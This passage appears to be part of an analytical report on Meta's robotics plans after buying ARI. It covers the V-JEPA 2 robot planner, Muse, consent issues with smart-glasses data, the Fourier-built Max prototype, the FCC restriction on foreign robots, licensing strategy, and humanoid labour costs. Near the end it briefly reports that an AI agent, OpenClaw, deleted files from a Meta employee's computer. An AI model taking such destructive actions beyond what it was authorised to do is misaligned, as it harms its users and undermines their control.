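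Few of the experiments behind Wang's argument needed that much money. Nvidia used about 20,000 hours of recordings. If Meta paid people $30 an hour to record themselves at work, the same amount would cost $600,000. A hundred humanoids at $50,000 each would cost $5 million. Processing the data and training the models would add to this, but a well-funded startup could afford it. Meta's main financial advantage is probably that it can keep paying if the first useful household humanoid is ten years away, while a startup has to show investors progress every year or two.

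Meta's money also helps it hire researchers, but they don't always stay. Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's foundation-model team, with a pay package that MacRumors put at $200 million. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse. He had joined less than a year earlier. A few such departures would matter a great deal to a team as small as ARI's.

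### V-JEPA 2 as a robot planner

V-JEPA 2 is the Meta world model with the clearest published results on robots. In *V-JEPA 2* (June 2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta describe how they first trained a large network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict a numerical summary of the hidden parts from the rest. This is easier than predicting every pixel, because the network can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the background.

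That stage taught the network how scenes change, but not how a robot's own movements change them. Assran and colleagues then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm from the public DROID collection. This network receives the summary of the current image, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the summary of the next image. The recordings didn't need labels saying what the task was or whether it succeeded.

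The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controls a robot by planning:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup standing on a plate. The first network turns it into a summary, z_goal, and turns the current camera image into another, z.
2. The program draws several hundred candidate movements at random. For each movement a, the second network predicts the resulting summary, P(z, s, a), where s is the arm's current position.
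3. The program scores each candidate by ‖P(z, s, a) − z_goal‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted summary and the goal. Lower is better.
4. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones close to them and repeats this several times.
5. The robot makes the best movement found, takes a new picture and starts again.

Suppose a summary had three numbers and the goal was (2, 0, 5). If moving left would lead to (1, 0, 4), its score is 1 + 0 + 1, or 2. Moving down would lead to (2, 1, 5), for a score of 1, so the robot moves down. It looks again after each movement, so one bad prediction doesn't necessarily ruin the rest of the job.

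Assran and colleagues tested the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. They compared it with Octo, an openly released imitation policy that they had trained further on DROID. Each result covers 20 attempts:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a target position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasping a box | 25% | 0% |
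| Picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Picking up a box and putting it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

The 80 per cent figure comes from 20 attempts, so its margin of error is about 18 points either way, but the lead over Octo on the two longest tasks is too large to be luck. Surprisingly, the robot did better at moving the box than at merely grasping it. One likely reason is that the researchers also supplied photographs of the intermediate stages for the longer job, so a person had in effect done part of the planning.

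These results give some support to Wang's premise about human experience. The model worked in new laboratories after training on at least 16,000 times as much internet video as robot data. Much of that video showed people. The model learned from them how the world behaves, but not how to do a job, so it could not have learned from the video that a dirty cup belongs in a dishwasher.

The planner was also much too slow to control a humanoid directly. It took about 16 seconds to choose each movement, and a typical balance controller issues 800 commands in that time. Planning with V-JEPA 2 was still far faster than with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, which took about four minutes per movement. A humanoid could use a slow planner to decide where its hand should go while a faster policy did the rest.

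Camera position is a harder problem, because the planner had no information about where the camera was and had to predict from the picture alone which way the arm would move. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked well. A humanoid's cameras are in its head and move whenever it walks or leans, so this weakness would matter far more than for a fixed arm.

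Meta released V-JEPA 2's code and trained model publicly, so ARI could have used them without joining Meta. Working at Meta would help more if the team could learn from the people who built the model, but Yann LeCun, the scientist most closely associated with this line of research, left in late 2025 to start a world-model company.

The Meta models that robots use most readily, SAM and DINO, are also openly available, so neither was a reason to sell the company. SAM outlines the objects in a picture, and DINO turns an image into features that other programs can use. In July 2026 Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described how its models were helping assistive-robotics researchers at the University of Pittsburgh. Pinto's group had already used SAM in OK-Robot, which fetched objects in unfamiliar homes.

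### What Muse could do in a robot

Meta uses the name Muse for both a family of AI models and its assistant. MSL released the first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Quartz described it as proprietary. By September, Albergotti was describing Muse as a new family of open-source models with an assistant.

Bosworth has told staff that the humanoid is meant to be Muse's "physical embodiment" and able to do practical tasks in the home, according to TMTPost's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. This is a product idea, and Meta does not appear to have published any test of Muse controlling a robot.

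A model of this kind could still do a lot for a robot. If somebody asked the robot to clear up after breakfast, Muse could work out that the milk goes in the refrigerator and the cups in the dishwasher, choose a policy for each step, and check a picture afterwards to see whether the step had worked. Checking results this way already helped in Pinto's home experiments, but the model used there was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is available to anybody with an account. A robot company can therefore get this kind of help without owning a language model.

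Muse could also be the starting point for a vision-language-action model. ARI's team may have an advantage here because it works in the division that develops Muse and can presumably use unreleased versions, the training software and the advice of the people who wrote it. It is unclear how much this advantage matters, because Physical Intelligence has become one of the leaders in the field even though it built its early robot models on a small open model from Google.

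The onboard computer limits what Muse can do in a robot. Meta's prototype humanoid uses Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a chip designed for robots. The top version has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read about 273 gigabytes a second. A language model normally has to read all its active parameters, the numbers it uses in a calculation, for every word it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters, each stored in half a byte, would have to read 50 gigabytes per word, so it could produce at most five or six words a second. That is enough for slow conversation but far below the 700 words a second that a simple word-by-word controller for two arms would need.

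Meta could run a much smaller version of Muse on the robot or keep the large one in a data centre. If the model were in a data centre, the robot would have to send pictures of the home over the internet and still balance and stop safely when the connection failed. A Muse robot would therefore depend on small, fast policies, ARI's speciality, for most of its physical skill.

In TechRadar's *Meta's rumored humanoid robot is another AI services Trojan horse*, Lance Ulanoff argues that companies want home robots because they need people to adopt their AI services. That would explain Meta's interest in putting Muse in a robot even if Muse did little for the robot.

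### Smart glasses and consent

Meta makes two kinds of glasses that are relevant to training robots. Its Aria research glasses have several cameras and can track the wearer's hands. Robots have learned short tasks from Aria recordings alone. But Pinto already had Aria glasses at NYU before the sale, and researchers at other universities have them too. Meta employees presumably get new hardware sooner and in larger numbers.

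The second kind is the glasses Meta sells to the public with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban. EssilorLuxottica reported sales of more than 7 million pairs in 2025. If 1 per cent of those buyers recorded an hour of housework a week, Meta would receive 70,000 hours a week, passing Nvidia's 20,854 hours in a little over two days. A robot company without a popular wearable camera could not collect recordings that quickly.

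An hour of recording from ordinary glasses would be less useful than an hour from Aria. The standard Ray-Ban model has a single camera, which makes it harder to measure depth or follow a hand that moves behind an object. Accurate hand tracking mattered a lot in both Nvidia's experiments and *HumanEgo*. Better software may recover some of what one camera misses, and having more recordings may make up for some of the rest.

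Consent is probably the bigger obstacle. In October 2024, Meta told TechCrunch that it could train its AI on images that people in the United States and Canada asked the glasses' assistant to analyse, but that it did not train on photos and videos that people took with the glasses and kept to themselves. In April 2025, The Verge reported that Meta was changing the settings so that the assistant's camera use stayed enabled unless the owner turned off the "Hey Meta" voice command. Meta could also store voice recordings for up to a year, and owners could delete them but no longer opt out of storage. Meta repeated that it did not use pictures in the phone's camera roll for training.

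On those terms, somebody who asked the glasses to translate a menu had agreed to let Meta learn from that picture, but not from a recording of an hour spent washing up. The picture is almost useless for training a robot, because imitation learning needs continuous recordings of hands at work. Meta does not appear to have announced any plan to train robots on its customers' recordings. To do so, it would need either new terms or a separate opt-in programme.

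An owner who agrees to record at home cannot consent for everyone else there. The glasses show a small light while recording, but a visitor may miss it or not know what it means, and a child cannot give meaningful consent. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of the glasses to a face-search service and used them to identify strangers. Early in 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that contract workers in Kenya, who labelled footage from the glasses for Meta, had seen people undressing and other intimate scenes. Meta said contractors sometimes review content that people share with its assistant. Recordings for home robots would show more of people's private lives, because they would have to include the bedrooms and bathrooms where the robots will work.

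European data-protection law is another difficulty because it limits companies to using personal data for the purpose they collected it for, or for a compatible one. If Meta collected data to answer a glasses wearer's question about a shirt, a court might well decide that training a robot to fold shirts is not a compatible purpose.

Technical measures could reduce the intrusion. Meta has released software that blurs faces and number plates, and a robot can learn to load a dishwasher without recognising anybody. Pinto's AINA system went further by giving its policy only points on the objects and the fingertips. If the glasses could calculate those points themselves, they could delete the video. A vision-language-action model, however, learns from the images, and blurring faces would leave other private details visible, such as a prescription on the kitchen table.

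Paying volunteers avoids most of these problems. Meta has done this with Ego4D, a collection it made with universities. For it, 931 people in nine countries recorded 3,670 hours of daily life. But that is less than a fifth of what Nvidia used, other researchers can also get it, and Meta's rivals can pay volunteers too. Investors are already backing companies that specialise in this. In November 2026 TechNode listed a $100 million funding round for GenRobot AI, a startup that supplies robot-training data. So Meta's advantage is its cameras and tracking software, which will give it a large store of recordings only if its customers agree to share theirs.

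Meta's wristband is less obvious but may be more distinctive, and an independent ARI would have found it hard to copy. The band, which Meta started selling with a pair of glasses in September 2025, detects electrical signals from the forearm muscles so that the wearer can control the glasses' display with small finger movements. These signals generally get stronger as a person grips harder, so the band might provide a rough measure of force, which video lacks, without the gloves that Pinto's group used. It would have to distinguish a firm grip from a bent wrist, and there seems to be no published robot experiment with it.

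### Max, the prototype built with Fourier

On 31 October 2026 The Information reported that Meta had built a humanoid prototype with Fourier, a Shanghai company that started with rehabilitation robots in 2015. Meta calls the robot Max internally. According to TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026), the two companies built it in about three months, and it has speakers in its chest, a face that imitates human expressions and five-fingered hands that can pick up small objects. TMTPost adds that the robot has its own motion-control software platform.

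Most accounts say Max is about 1.5 metres (five feet) tall and weighs 48 kg. Ulanoff gives the same weight in pounds but a height of 4.5 feet (1.37 metres). This is probably a mistake, perhaps from reading 1.5 metres as 4.5 feet.

Meta showed Max to employees at an internal event in late August and started on Max 2 in September. Miller spent almost two months at Fourier's factory, according to *Meta's reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* (Liu and Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Max 2 is due to get a redesigned torso, better hands, a projector and extra sensors to help it handle stairs. These are sensible priorities for a household robot, because the hands address its hardest problem and stairs are one of the few good reasons to give it legs.

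Nearly all of these details come from The Information's unnamed sources, so the many articles that repeat them do not independently confirm them. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026). Fourier told the Global Times only that it would share any updates through official channels. But Meta confirmed the collaboration and called it research and experimentation, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026). The project's existence is therefore fairly certain, but the timetable and the design of Max 2 are less so.

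Meta also said that it did not plan to sell these machines. That is compatible with TMTPost's account that Meta eventually aims to make a consumer robot, with no launch date, since companies rarely sell early prototypes. Liu and Tao found that Meta had advertised for a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai in September. In October it advertised for a product design engineer for the Studio in Shenzhen, to work on everything from early design to mass production. These advertisements suggest that Meta was at least preparing for manufacturing, though they do not show that it had decided to build a factory.

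Three months is a very short time to develop a humanoid from nothing. Fourier had already produced several generations of them, including the GR-1 that Wang's university group used in 2024, so Max is probably based heavily on existing designs. That makes it weaker evidence that Meta already had the hardware on which Wang's argument depends. Meta's team knew what it wanted, but it went to a supplier that would also have sold robots to ARI.

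### The American restriction on foreign robots

The choice of a Chinese partner creates a problem with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before a company can import, market or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids, to its Covered List of equipment that it cannot authorise. Its fact sheet cites a finding by national security agencies that such robots could collect data for surveillance of Americans or let an attacker take control remotely (FCC, 2026). Models that already had authorisation can stay on sale.

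The rule covers far more than Chinese brands. According to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the category includes networked mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, have sensors and can navigate at least partly by themselves. A robot designed in California but assembled in Shanghai counts as foreign. To count as domestic, a robot generally has to be made in the United States from domestic components that account for more than 65 per cent of its cost. Commercially available off-the-shelf products have an alternative way to qualify, but a robot still in development can't use it.

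A consumer version of Max built in Fourier's factory would fall within the ban. Moving only the final assembly to the United States might not be enough. If the robot cost $20,000 to make, American components would have to account for more than $13,000 of that. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst whom Liu and Tao interviewed, attributed the low price of Chinese robots largely to local motors, gears and sensors, the parts Meta would need to replace.

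Meta could apply for a Conditional Approval, which the US Department of War grants if it finds that a device poses no unacceptable risk. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reported one such exception, a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots. But a robot that carries cameras around private homes is a harder case than one in a chip factory. The commission also narrowed its similar ban on foreign drones within two weeks of announcing it, so the rule for robots may change before Meta has anything to sell.

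Meta started on Max 2 more than a month after the ban, so it evidently still considered the work worthwhile. It may plan to learn from Fourier and manufacture elsewhere, to sell first in other countries, or to wait for an exemption. The ban matters less for research than for sales, but it also covers imports, so it could make it harder to supply new Chinese prototypes to researchers in San Diego and New York.

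### ARI's team since May

Very little is publicly known about what ARI's team has done since the purchase. Meta does not appear to have announced any model, robot or paper from the team.

It is unclear whether the ARI team had any part in building Max. If Meta finished the prototype shortly before showing it in late August, the three months of work began around the end of May, a few weeks after the deal. Max needs whole-body control, which Meta named as one of ARI's strengths, and Wang's group had experience with a Fourier humanoid. But Fourier could have supplied the walking software itself, and accounts of Max mention Miller and Bosworth, not Pinto or Wang. The team had also just arrived at Meta, in a different division.

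The world model for dexterous hands would suit the team at least as well. MSL was already working on it in 2025, and it requires the founders' experience with touch and human recordings. The work could also take well over half a year to produce anything worth showing, so the silence since May is weak evidence that the team has achieved little.

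## Selling robots or selling the software inside them

What ARI's team should build depends on what Meta intends to sell. A company that sells its own robot needs software that works very well on that robot, but software licensed to other robot makers has to work acceptably on many different bodies, including some that the company's engineers have never handled. Meta has talked about licensing since early 2025, but its most visible robot project so far is its own humanoid.

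### Robots, parts and platforms

A company that sells finished robots charges for the whole machine and is responsible for everything that goes wrong with it. A parts supplier sells robot makers a component, such as a motor, a chip or a trained model, which they can replace if a rival offers a better one.

A platform is a common base on which other companies build products. Samsung and others build phones on Google's Android, and developers write apps that run on all of them. The apps attract buyers, the buyers attract more developers, and a phone maker that leaves Android loses the apps. A supplier of robot software can have several customers and still be selling only a part. To gain a similar hold over them, it would need developers to write skills that worked on every robot with its software, or robots from different makers to send their experience back to a shared model that improved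 for everyone.

Selling robots could bring in much more per unit than licensing the software. Suppose a home robot sells for $20,000 and its maker keeps $4,000 after costs. A million robots would then bring in $4 billion. A software supplier that charged $500 per robot would receive $500 million, and would need about 35 million robots a year to match what Reality Labs lost in 2024. Licensing therefore makes sense for Meta only if the number of robots becomes enormous, or if the software earns money after the sale.

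### Bosworth's reasons

People familiar with the project told Bloomberg in February 2025 that Meta's larger ambition was to make AI, sensors and software for robots that other companies would build and sell. They compared this to what Android and Qualcomm's chips did for phones (*Meta plans major investment into AI-powered humanoid robots*, carried by The Edge Malaysia, 2025). Meta had discussed the plan with the robot makers Unitree and Figure. When Meta bought ARI fifteen months later, Quartz repeated the comparison and added that Meta planned to open its tools to the wider industry.

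Android is a closer model for Meta than Qualcomm, and it is the one Bosworth used. Google mostly gives Android away and earns money from searches and app sales on Android phones, while Qualcomm charges for its chips. SiliconANGLE speculated that Meta might sell a low-power version of its MIA500 AI chip for humanoids, but Meta's own prototype runs on an Nvidia chip.

"I don't care about us being the hardware manufacturers," Bosworth told Heath in September 2025. Any company could use Meta's software "as long as your robot meets these specs." His main reason was that software is the bottleneck. Robots can run and do flips, he said, because the ground is very stable, but a robot that picked up a glass of water would probably crush it or spill the water. The data needed to fix this did not exist, so somebody had to create it. He said Meta would not have started without its new AI lab. In a memo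 to staff that February, he had given another reason, that Meta's existing work on hand tracking, low-bandwidth computing and always-on sensors was also useful for robots.

Engadget's *Meta wants to become the Android of robotics* took the interview to mean that licensing could be Meta's real business. But Bosworth did not name a licensee, a price or a date, and Heath concluded that Meta still had a lot to work out.

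### Testing the comparison with Android

The comparison depends on four premises:

1. Many companies will make robots.
2. Their bodies will be similar enough to run the same software.
3. Good software will be scarcer than good hardware.
4. The makers will be willing to depend on Meta for it.

Many companies make robots, but they are in a weaker position than phone makers were when Google launched Android. Companies such as HTC and Samsung already sold phones in large numbers and needed a better operating system. Most humanoid makers are still looking for work that their robots can do reliably, so they would have to pay a licence fee with investors' money. Many of the manufacturers with the lowest prices are Chinese, and the American restriction on foreign-made robots would keep their new models out of Meta's home market.

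Some layers of the software transfer between similar bodies more easily than others. A large model that sets where the hands should go can work on several robots, as π0.7 and some of the policies from Pinto's group have done. The balance controller beneath it is much more tied to one body, because training adapts it to particular masses and motors. Nvidia's controller needed retraining for another small humanoid.

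A robot platform would therefore probably combine a shared model with a separate controller for each body, much as Android relies on drivers written for each phone's components. ARI's team would be well suited to training those controllers, since Wang's group has already moved skills between two Unitree humanoids.

A small drop in performance when software moves from one robot to another matters more than it would on a phone. If a policy completes 99 per cent of steps on Meta's robot and 97 per cent on a licensee's, its success rate on a ten-step chore falls from 90 to 74 per cent. Customers would blame the licensee. Strict specifications for cameras, hands and motor delays would reduce the loss, but they would also make the robots more alike, and manufacturers have little reason to welcome rules that leave them competing only on price. Someone would also have to take responsibility for injuries.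 According to The Edge Malaysia, Meta planned to develop safety tools for dangers such as a hand caught in a robot's joint or a robot that runs out of power mid-task.

Bosworth told Heath that a robot hand doesn't need 23 degrees of freedom (independent movements) and that "two thumbs would be nice." A simpler hand would be cheaper and easier for manufacturers to copy. But no recording of a person shows what to do with a second thumb, so a two-thumbed hand would benefit less from the human data that Wang considers essential. The remark was offhand, and Max has ordinary five-fingered hands, but whoever writes the specifications will have to choose between making the hand cheaper and making it more like a human's.

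There is good evidence that software for handling objects is scarce, but poor evidence that software for balance is. How quickly Meta and Fourier built Max supports Bosworth's view that hardware isn't the main obstacle, although Brooks's complaint about the durability of robot fingers still stands. However, controllers that follow human movements went from rare to cheap in about two years. If software for dexterity follows the same path, several suppliers will have it and none will be able to charge much. For Meta to profit, software has to stay scarce and Meta's has to be among the best. Nobody outside the company has seen a robot model from ARI's team.

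The weakest premise is that robot makers would be willing to depend on Meta. Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025, the same month Bloomberg reported Meta's talks with Figure. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a robot company can't outsource its AI any more than it can outsource its hardware. A maker that gave Meta its robots' data would also help a possible competitor, since Meta has never ruled out building a robot of its own.

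Meta has tried licensing its software to other manufacturers before, with headsets. In April 2024 it announced that Asus and Lenovo would build headsets on Horizon OS, the operating system of its Quest devices. By December 2025 it had paused the programme to concentrate on its own hardware, and neither company had released a headset. Robot makers therefore have reason to ask whether Meta would do the same to them. The most likely licensees are small manufacturers without an AI laboratory, which would otherwise have to depend on Google or Nvidia.

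### What the rivals sell

Google is already doing much of what Bosworth described. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* presents its model as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot." In July 2026, three months after Meta hired ARI's team partly for whole-body control, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a version that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that dexterity still lagged. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also reported faster learning.

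Google also offers a companion model that interprets video, uses other software and coordinates several robots (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Developers can use it through the Gemini API, Google's paid connection to its models (iClarified, *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics ER 2 With Multi-Robot Collaboration*, 2026). This makes the model easy to adopt and to replace with a competitor's, so for now Google is closer to a parts supplier than to the owner of a platform like Android.

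Google has tied itself to manufacturers in other ways. It joined a $350 million funding round for the humanoid maker Apptronik, according to techpartner.news' *Meta plans investments into AI-driven humanoid robots*. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics announced that it would use Google DeepMind's models in its Atlas humanoid. Atlas has a ready customer in Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics and wants the robots for industrial work. But Boston Dynamics had yet to begin the large-scale production it expected when *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now* (Pearl, 2026) reported in October that Rohit Prasad had been appointed chief executive.

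Announcements are plentiful in this business, and evidence that somebody has bought or used the product is much rarer:

| Company | What it sells | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips, with openly released models to run on them | Meta's prototype uses its Jetson Thor chip, and other laboratories have adapted its humanoid controller |
| Google DeepMind | Models for other companies' robots | Boston Dynamics has agreed to use them, which is not yet a count of working robots |
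| Figure | Whole humanoids with its own AI | Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded over 90,000 parts at a BMW factory |
| Tesla | Whole humanoids with its own AI | Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of factory work |
| 1X | A home humanoid, for $20,000 or $499 a month | Customers have been able to order since October 2025, but an order is not a delivery |
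| Amazon (Fauna) | A small humanoid for developers | Research laboratories bought it before Amazon did, and Disney was an early customer |

Nvidia has the strongest position among the suppliers because it can give its models away and earn money from the chips. In 2025 Bosworth said that Nvidia and Qualcomm were competing to be the backbone of humanoids and that Meta was considering its options. A year later Meta was Nvidia's customer. If Meta licensed its software for robots with Jetson chips, Nvidia would earn money from every robot, whether or not Meta did.

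Tesla, Figure and 1X design the body and the AI together, so they can change a finger and retrain the policy without needing another company's agreement. They also keep the recordings. Bosworth doubts that this will be enough for Tesla. He told Heath that Tesla gets driving data from its customers' cars, but he couldn't see where it would get the equivalent for robots. The objection is fair, but it applies to any company without many robots at work, including Meta. This is why human recordings matter so much to Meta's plan.

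Amazon bought a product as well as a team. Fauna had introduced Sprout, a humanoid 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) tall, less than two months before the purchase. An Associated Press report in Fortune describes Sprout as more a platform for software developers than a robot. It costs $50,000 and can dance, pick up a teddy bear and get out of a chair, but it can't lift anything heavy. Sales of 500 a year would bring in $25 million, which is negligible to Amazon, so the company presumably wanted the engineers and a way into the home. It had already tried to buy the vacuum maker iRobot, but gave up in 2024 after regulators objected.

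Unlike ARI, Fauna kept its name and chief executive. If Amazon keeps selling Sprout to laboratories, researchers there may get used to writing software for it. That would be a cheap way to start a platform. Pinto, who helped found Fauna, now works for a competitor that has a similar ambition but nothing for outside developers to buy.

### A product or a reference design

A reference design is a complete working product that a supplier makes to show other manufacturers how to use its technology. Google did this with its Nexus phones, which HTC, Samsung, LG and others built for it. Max could serve the same purpose.

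There is a strong case that Meta is concentrating on software. In February 2025, the people who described the plan to Bloomberg said that Meta needed prototypes to test a platform, whether or not it ever sold a robot. They also said it would use existing components and work with established manufacturers as soon as it could, which matches its arrangement with Fourier. Meta would probably need to try its software on a real robot before it could write specifications for other companies' robots. BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発 Museの「身体」として* (2026), a Japanese summary of the Max report, also took the use of an outside partner as a sign that Meta was focusing on software.

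The case that Meta wants to sell a robot is about as strong. TechNode and TMTPost both described the prototypes as groundwork for a consumer robot. The projector planned for Max 2 would be a strange priority if the purpose were to test whether a policy can run on other companies' hardware. A reference design also needs other companies to use it, and Meta does not appear to have published robot specifications, released a developer kit or named a manufacturer that will use its software.

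Meta can keep both plans open for a while. It sold Quest headsets for almost five years before it offered the operating system to other manufacturers, and it could follow the same order with robots. For now, the evidence slightly favours a Meta robot first, with licensing as an option that is easy to keep open. Starting with one robot body would also be easier for ARI's team, because everyone could train and test on the same hands and cameras. The clearest sign of a platform would be the same Meta software doing useful work on a second company's robot.

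### Robots as a channel for AI services

Ulanoff wrote in TechRadar that companies such as Tesla, Figure and Meta want home robots as a channel for their AI services, because they need consumers to adopt these services to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars they are spending on AI. If he is right, selling robots or licences matters less to these companies than getting people to use their AI services.

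Meta's own statements give this some support. Bosworth wrote in a 2025 memo that robotics would "only accrue value to Meta AI and our mixed and augmented reality programs," and Meta has internally described the humanoid as a body for Muse. Meta may also have a way to charge for the service on other companies' machines. Fortune's *Meta prepares to join the cloud infrastructure fray* (2026) described a Bloomberg report that Meta planned to let developers, who could include robot makers, pay to run models such as Muse Spark on its computers. This would fit the Android comparison well, since Google wanted Android on as many phones as possible mainly so that people would keep using its search engine.

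This is a plausible explanation of Meta's motives, but it doesn't make the business easier. An AI subscription at $20 a month brings in $1,200 over five years, or 6 per cent of the price of a $20,000 robot, so Meta could not give robots away to gain subscribers. It can already reach people through their phones and glasses at far lower cost. Somebody who spends $20,000 will expect the robot to do the housework, so the AI service still depends on how well the robot's hands work.

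Deciding when to ask for permission is also harder for a robot than for a software agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions but can carry on with lower-risk tasks that its user has already authorised. It also mentions that a different agent, OpenClaw, deleted files from a Meta employee's computer. Files often have backups, but a robot clearing a kitchen table has to decide whether to throw away papers that may have no copy. If it asks about every piece of paper, it saves its owner little effort, and if it never asks, it will eventually throw away something important, such as a birth certificate.

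## The labour market that humanoid robots are meant to enter

ARI said it was building AI for "high-value labor markets", which could mean jobs with high wages, occupations with a large total wage bill, or jobs that employers struggle to fill. A robot that suits one of these markets may be useless in another.

### What "high-value" can mean

High wages make each hour of a robot's work more valuable. A robot that costs $40 an hour can compete with an electrician who costs $60, but not with a warehouse worker who costs $30. An electrician, though, crawls through attics, diagnoses faults and rarely does quite the same job twice. Robots are bad at that kind of work.

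The total wage bill is the number of workers multiplied by what each one costs. A million workers at $55,000 a year cost their employers $55 billion, while ten thousand specialists at $400,000 cost only $4 billion. Investors usually have this kind of total in mind. Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged warehouse robot Digit, claims a $1 trillion market in American manufacturing, distribution and logistics, according to *The First Humanoid Robot IPO Puts a Price on Replacing You*, a blog analysis from Live in the Future. That figure is a ceiling rather than a sales forecast, because Digit moves containers, while a warehouse worker also packs boxes, clears jams and mops up spills.

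The same blog cites official figures for February 2026 of 439,000 job openings in manufacturing and 306,000 in transport, warehousing and utilities, and describes them as jobs that employers cannot fill. Many of these openings probably come from ordinary turnover. Sacra's investor research report *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics* says that in some warehouse roles, about as many people leave in a year as there are jobs. At that rate, a warehouse with 1,000 such jobs that takes 30 days to hire each replacement would have about 82 openings on any given day, even if it eventually filled every one.

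Housework, which TechCrunch gave as an example of the work ARI had in mind, fits none of these meanings well. People who do their own laundry earn no wage for it, so they add nothing to a wage bill, and they advertise no vacancy. Paid cleaners earn low wages. Sparenblek, in *Race to Infinite Labor*, an analysis for the investment bank William Blair, argues that the value lies in recovered time as well as lower costs. A family that spends ten hours a week on chores, and would pay $15 an hour to avoid them, would value a robot that did them all at $7,800 a year. A disabled person who could stay at home because of the robot might value it at several times that.

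### The cost of an hour of human work

A robot's price per hour means little if it works slowly or needs a person to watch it. A better measure is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

c = (K + U + S) / (H × v)

K is the yearly cost of the purchase, U is upkeep and S is supervision. H is the number of hours the robot runs in a year, and v is its speed divided by a person's.

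Suppose a robot costs $10,000 a year in capital and $5,000 in upkeep, and runs for 3,000 hours a year at half a person's speed. It does 1,500 hours' worth of human work for $15,000, or $10 an hour. If a person paid $25 an hour has to supervise it for a tenth of the time it runs, the 300 hours of supervision add $7,500 and raise the cost to $15 an hour. Supervision is expensive for a slow robot because the customer pays for it according to how long the robot runs, not how much work it completes. Failures reduce the robot's effective speed further, and robots still fail often on long tasks.

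### Redoing the sum with 2026 prices

Agility had to publish its planned prices when it registered to list on the stock market. A customer would pay about $200,000 for the next Digit, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). The total over an expected five-year life is $400,000, or $80,000 a year. A subscription at $8,500 a month, plus a $25,000 deployment fee spread over the same five years, comes to $107,000 a year. These prices are only illustrative, because customers will not get the first of these robots until 2027.

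Agility is aiming for at least 20,000 working hours per robot, or 4,000 a year. Its current robots may work less than that. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes Digit working two four-hour shifts a day at a car-parts factory in South Carolina owned by the German company Schaeffler. At five days a week, that comes to about 2,000 hours a year.

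Good figures for speed are scarce. Live in the Future puts Digit at roughly human speed for carrying boxes. Michael Tam, chief brand officer of the Chinese maker UBTech, told the Financial Times that his company's Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only in tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). His estimate is fairly credible because a company has little reason to understate its product's performance.

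With Agility's prices, an hour's worth of human work costs:

| Conditions | Purchase | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 hours a year at human speed | $20 | $27 |
| 2,000 hours a year at human speed | $40 | $54 |
| 4,000 hours a year at half speed | $40 | $54 |
| 4,000 hours at half speed, supervised a tenth of the time at $25 an hour | $45 | $59 |

An entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays $20 an hour, and an American warehouse worker costs about $30 with benefits and overheads. Digit can cost less than a person only if it works two full shifts a day at close to human speed with hardly any help. Agility has said its robots cost $10 to $25 an hour. To reach $10 at the new purchase price, a robot would have to work at human speed for 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. The $10 figure may refer to an earlier model or to expected savings.

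Customers may keep little of any saving. Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, told Ars Technica that the subscription would charge "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor", according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). At $30 an hour, the monthly fee would cover 283 hours of a person's work, so a warehouse saves money only if its robot does the work of more than about 1.6 full-time workers.

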